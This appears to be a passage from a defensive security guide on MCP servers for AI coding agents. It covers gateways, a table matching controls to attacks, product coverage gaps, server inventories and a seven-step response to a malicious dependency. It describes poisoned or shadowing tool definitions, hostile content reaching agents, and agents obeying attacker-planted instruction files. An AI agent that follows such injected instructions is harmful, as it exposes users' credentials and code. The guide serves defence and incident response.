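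In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the agent works in a virtual machine, while a proxy outside it holds the user's GitHub token and issues narrower credentials for use inside. Malware that copied everything in the machine wouldn't get the original token. It could still misuse the narrower credentials, and the agent could still open a harmful pull request with them.

### What a gateway can see

A gateway is a program that sits between hosts and MCP servers. The host connects to the gateway as if it were a server, and the gateway forwards requests to the real servers. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe several gateways, including Lasso Security's MCP-Gateway, which enforces access rules in one place, and MCP Guardian, which adds approval workflows and audit records.

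A gateway can act at each stage of a tool call:

- When a server sends its tool definitions, the gateway can remove tools that the company doesn't allow and hold back definitions that have changed.
- When the agent calls a tool, the gateway can reject arguments that contain an access token or a forbidden file path.
- When the result comes back, it can search the text for suspicious instructions, with the same errors as any other scanner.
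- It can log who made the call, with which arguments and with what result.

A single developer with three servers probably doesn't need this, but without it, a company with hundreds of developers would have to enforce the same rules on every laptop.

A gateway can't inspect what a server does outside MCP, so MIOU's malware download, which began before any tool call, would have bypassed it. Bishop Fox recommends running servers in dedicated environments that can reach only approved addresses, which could have blocked that download. This restriction would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, which added the attacker's address to emails it was already sending through Postmark, an approved service.

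MCP traffic also has to pass through the gateway. OpenAI distinguishes between MCP connections that start from the customer's environment and those that start from OpenAI's service. Connections from OpenAI's service bypass a firewall or gateway inside the company unless the company publishes the server through it.

A gateway also creates a single point of failure. It may hold tokens for every service, and an attacker who controls it can alter the definitions and results from every server. LiteLLM, one of the products in which OX Security found command-execution flaws, is a gateway. The gateway's logs may also contain passwords and customer data. The company should protect the gateway as carefully as its login system, give it a separate narrow token for each service, and decide in advance what happens when it fails. If agents can connect directly to servers when the gateway is down, an attacker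 may only need to overload it to bypass it. If they can't, everyone loses their tools until somebody repairs it.

### Which control stops which attack

The table assumes that each control works as intended. "Prevents" means the control can stop the attack before it does harm, and "limits" means it makes the attack less likely or less damaging. "Separate sessions" means keeping strangers' text away from powerful tools, which data-flow rules can do more precisely.

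| Attack | Review before connecting | Pinning and comparison | Narrow permissions and approvals | Isolated server | Separate sessions | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package | Prevents | Misses | Limits | Limits | Misses | Misses |
| Flaw in an honest server | Limits | Misses | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Poisoned or shadowing definition | Prevents | Misses | Limits | Misses | Limits | Limits |
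| Harmful update to a local package | Misses | Prevents | Limits | Limits | Misses | Misses |
| Changed definition on a remote server | Misses | Prevents | Limits | Misses | Limits | Prevents |
| Hostile content through an honest server | Misses | Misses | Limits | Misses | Limits | Limits |
| Attack on a remote server's login | Misses | Misses | Limits | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Server added to the host's settings | Misses | Limits | Prevents | Limits | Limits | Misses |

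Isolation limits the damage when a review has missed malicious code, but it prevents none of these attacks. Narrow permissions help in every row of the table, so setting them is the best use of an hour for a developer who has done nothing yet.

Pinning a tool definition doesn't help if the definition was poisoned from the start. Comparing the current definition with the pinned one protects against a later change only if it happens before the model reads the new text. An allowlist that only an administrator can change prevents an agent from adding a server, but an ordinary approval prompt might not. Stopping attacks on a login mostly requires a fix from the server's operator or the host's maker.

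### Where MCP security products leave gaps

For *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh and colleagues sorted 49 attacks by the part of an MCP system that should stop them first. They then judged which attacks each of 13 existing defences could detect, block or constrain. Averaging their percentages across the 13 defences gives this picture:

| Part of the system | Attacks | Average coverage | Best single defence |
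|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 4 | 8% | 50% |
| Client software | 11 | 12% | 36% |
| Host | 13 | 14% | 38% |
| Model | 9 | 16% | 44% |
| Server | 6 | 24% | 50% |
| Registry and supply chain | 6 | 26% | 100% |

Attacks on the transport, such as intercepting messages between client and server, have the least coverage, followed by attacks on client software and the host. Attacks on the host include stealing credentials, diverting agents into a different sequence of tool calls, and servers adding themselves to the host's settings.

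The researchers also name the supply chain as a persistent gap, but their figures don't support this well, since the supply chain has the highest average. They say less about client software, which has lower coverage than the host on both measures.

These percentages are judgements about what each product is designed to do, not test results. The study's tables are also inconsistent in places, including on Stacklok's ToolHive, the product behind the 100% figure, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

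The study also covers only products made for MCP. Ordinary HTTPS already protects against most interception, and a local stdio server sends nothing over a network, so the transport gap matters less to this developer than you would expect from the 8% figure. The host gap matters more, and she has to fill it with measures that no MCP product supplies, such as a container, a locked settings file and a narrower token.

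### Why inventories miss servers that package runners start

If a server turns out to be malicious, a company first needs to know who has run it. Ordinary software inventories often can't show this because they check places where installers leave records, such as the system's list of applications or a project's list of dependencies. Package runners such as npx and uvx don't have to add the server to either list. They download it into a cache folder and start it, and it may appear among the running programs only as `node` or `python`, until the developer closes the MCP host.

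An inventory that records a server's name and version may still not show which code ran, because a pinned server's dependencies can change, as they did on Corelight's workstation.

*An MCP Server Walks Into a Bar. It Orders on Your Tab* (Burke, 2026) describes similar blind spots in other security tools. Cloud monitoring products don't detect the server's process on the laptop, and data-leak tools don't detect tool calls made under a developer's identity. Burke reports finding unapproved servers at nearly every company where he runs trial deployments. His employer sells a product that finds these servers, and its prospective customers may have more of them than most companies do.

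The hosts' settings files are the best place to start an inventory of MCP servers. Microsoft lists their locations for several hosts, including `~/.cursor/mcp.json` for Cursor and `~/.codeium/windsurf/mcp_config.json` for Windsurf. Project folders can contain other settings files, such as `.mcp.json` and `.vscode/mcp.json`. An administrator can then check the full commands of running programs and the package runners' caches.

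For each server, the inventory should record:

- the host and the exact launch command or web address
- the version, with its lock file
- who approved it and when
- where it runs, and which credentials it can reach

Isolation can make it harder to keep an inventory of servers. Bishop Fox warns that developers who can't get a server approved may run it in a container or virtual machine, where the company is less likely to notice it. Giving developers a quick way to request a review therefore helps keep the inventory accurate.

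The company also needs logs, stored where neither the agent nor the servers can change them. OpenAI keeps records from its own coding agents to help explain their behaviour. A useful record of a tool call includes the time, the server's version, the arguments, the result and whether a person approved it. Tool-call logs would not have shown MIOU's malware download, so the company should log network connections too. Both logs would probably still have missed the hidden copies that `postmark-mcp` sent, because the server added the extra address itself and its connections to Postmark looked normal.

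### Six days with a malicious dependency

Suppose an advisory reports malware in one of the diagram server's dependencies, in the exact version that the developer's lock file lists. She ran the server under her own account for six days before she moved it into the container. She should assume that the malware could read everything in her account during those days.

1. **Establish what ran.** Her inventory and lock file show which version she had, on which machine and since when. If she had no inventory, she would skip to the next step and work this out later.
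2. **Disconnect.** She takes the laptop off the network and quits her host, which should stop the server. She removes the server's entry from the settings after saving a copy, but leaves its files in place. Going offline doesn't help with credentials that the attacker has already copied, so she shouldn't spend long on this.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** She copies the agent's session records, the server's logs, the settings files and the installed package to an external drive, and doesn't run anything from it. The package matters because the malicious version may disappear from npm, as `postmark-mcp` did. From another computer, she exports the code host's activity log before old entries expire.
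4. **Revoke credentials from a clean machine.** Malware on the laptop could steal the replacements as she typed them. She starts with credentials that could spread the attack, such as package-publishing tokens, her code-hosting token and the SSH key that can push to all 14 repositories. Then she replaces cloud keys, database passwords and the key for her model provider, and signs out of all browser sessions, because changing a password may not end them. She also revokes her remote servers' access at each service.
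5. **Look for anything the attacker added.** She compares the settings of every host on the laptop with her saved copies, including hosts she rarely uses. VS Code, for example, picks up servers from Copilot CLI's settings by default. She also checks instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, Git hooks, shell startup files and programs that start at login. At the code host, she looks for new SSH keys, access tokens and connected applications. She doesn't ask the agent to do this, since it might obey a file that the attacker left.
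6. **Rebuild the laptop.** She erases it and reinstalls the operating system, because a search can find malware but can't prove that none is left. She restores her documents, but not the old settings, package caches or startup files.
7. **Review the code.** She examines every commit, branch and pull request since the first of the six days, including those under her own name. An attacker with her token would appear as her, and so would the agent. Build scripts, dependency lists and instruction files deserve the most attention because they can run code on her colleagues' machines. If the company released software during that period, her colleagues may have to rebuild it from code they have checked.

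For the fourth step, the developer needs a list of everything her account could read, which is easier to make before an attack. The `selfpwn` command in a Bishop Fox training tool searches for such files and prints what it finds, which in a sample run included SSH keys and cloud credentials. Bishop Fox advises anyone who may have run a malicious server to treat every credential on the list as stolen. The developer keeps a copy of the list, without the secrets themselves, somewhere other than the laptop.

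Microsoft warns that restoring a workspace's files doesn't reverse network requests, deployments or changes to outside services. If responders find in the agent's records that it changed a setting at the code host, they have to change it back there.

She would have had much less work if she had used the container from the first day. The malware could have read the database schema and a login that worked only for that schema. She would have replaced the login, deleted the container and its diagrams, and checked the agent's records for commands it ran after reading the server's output. If she found any, she would still have had to treat the laptop as compromised.
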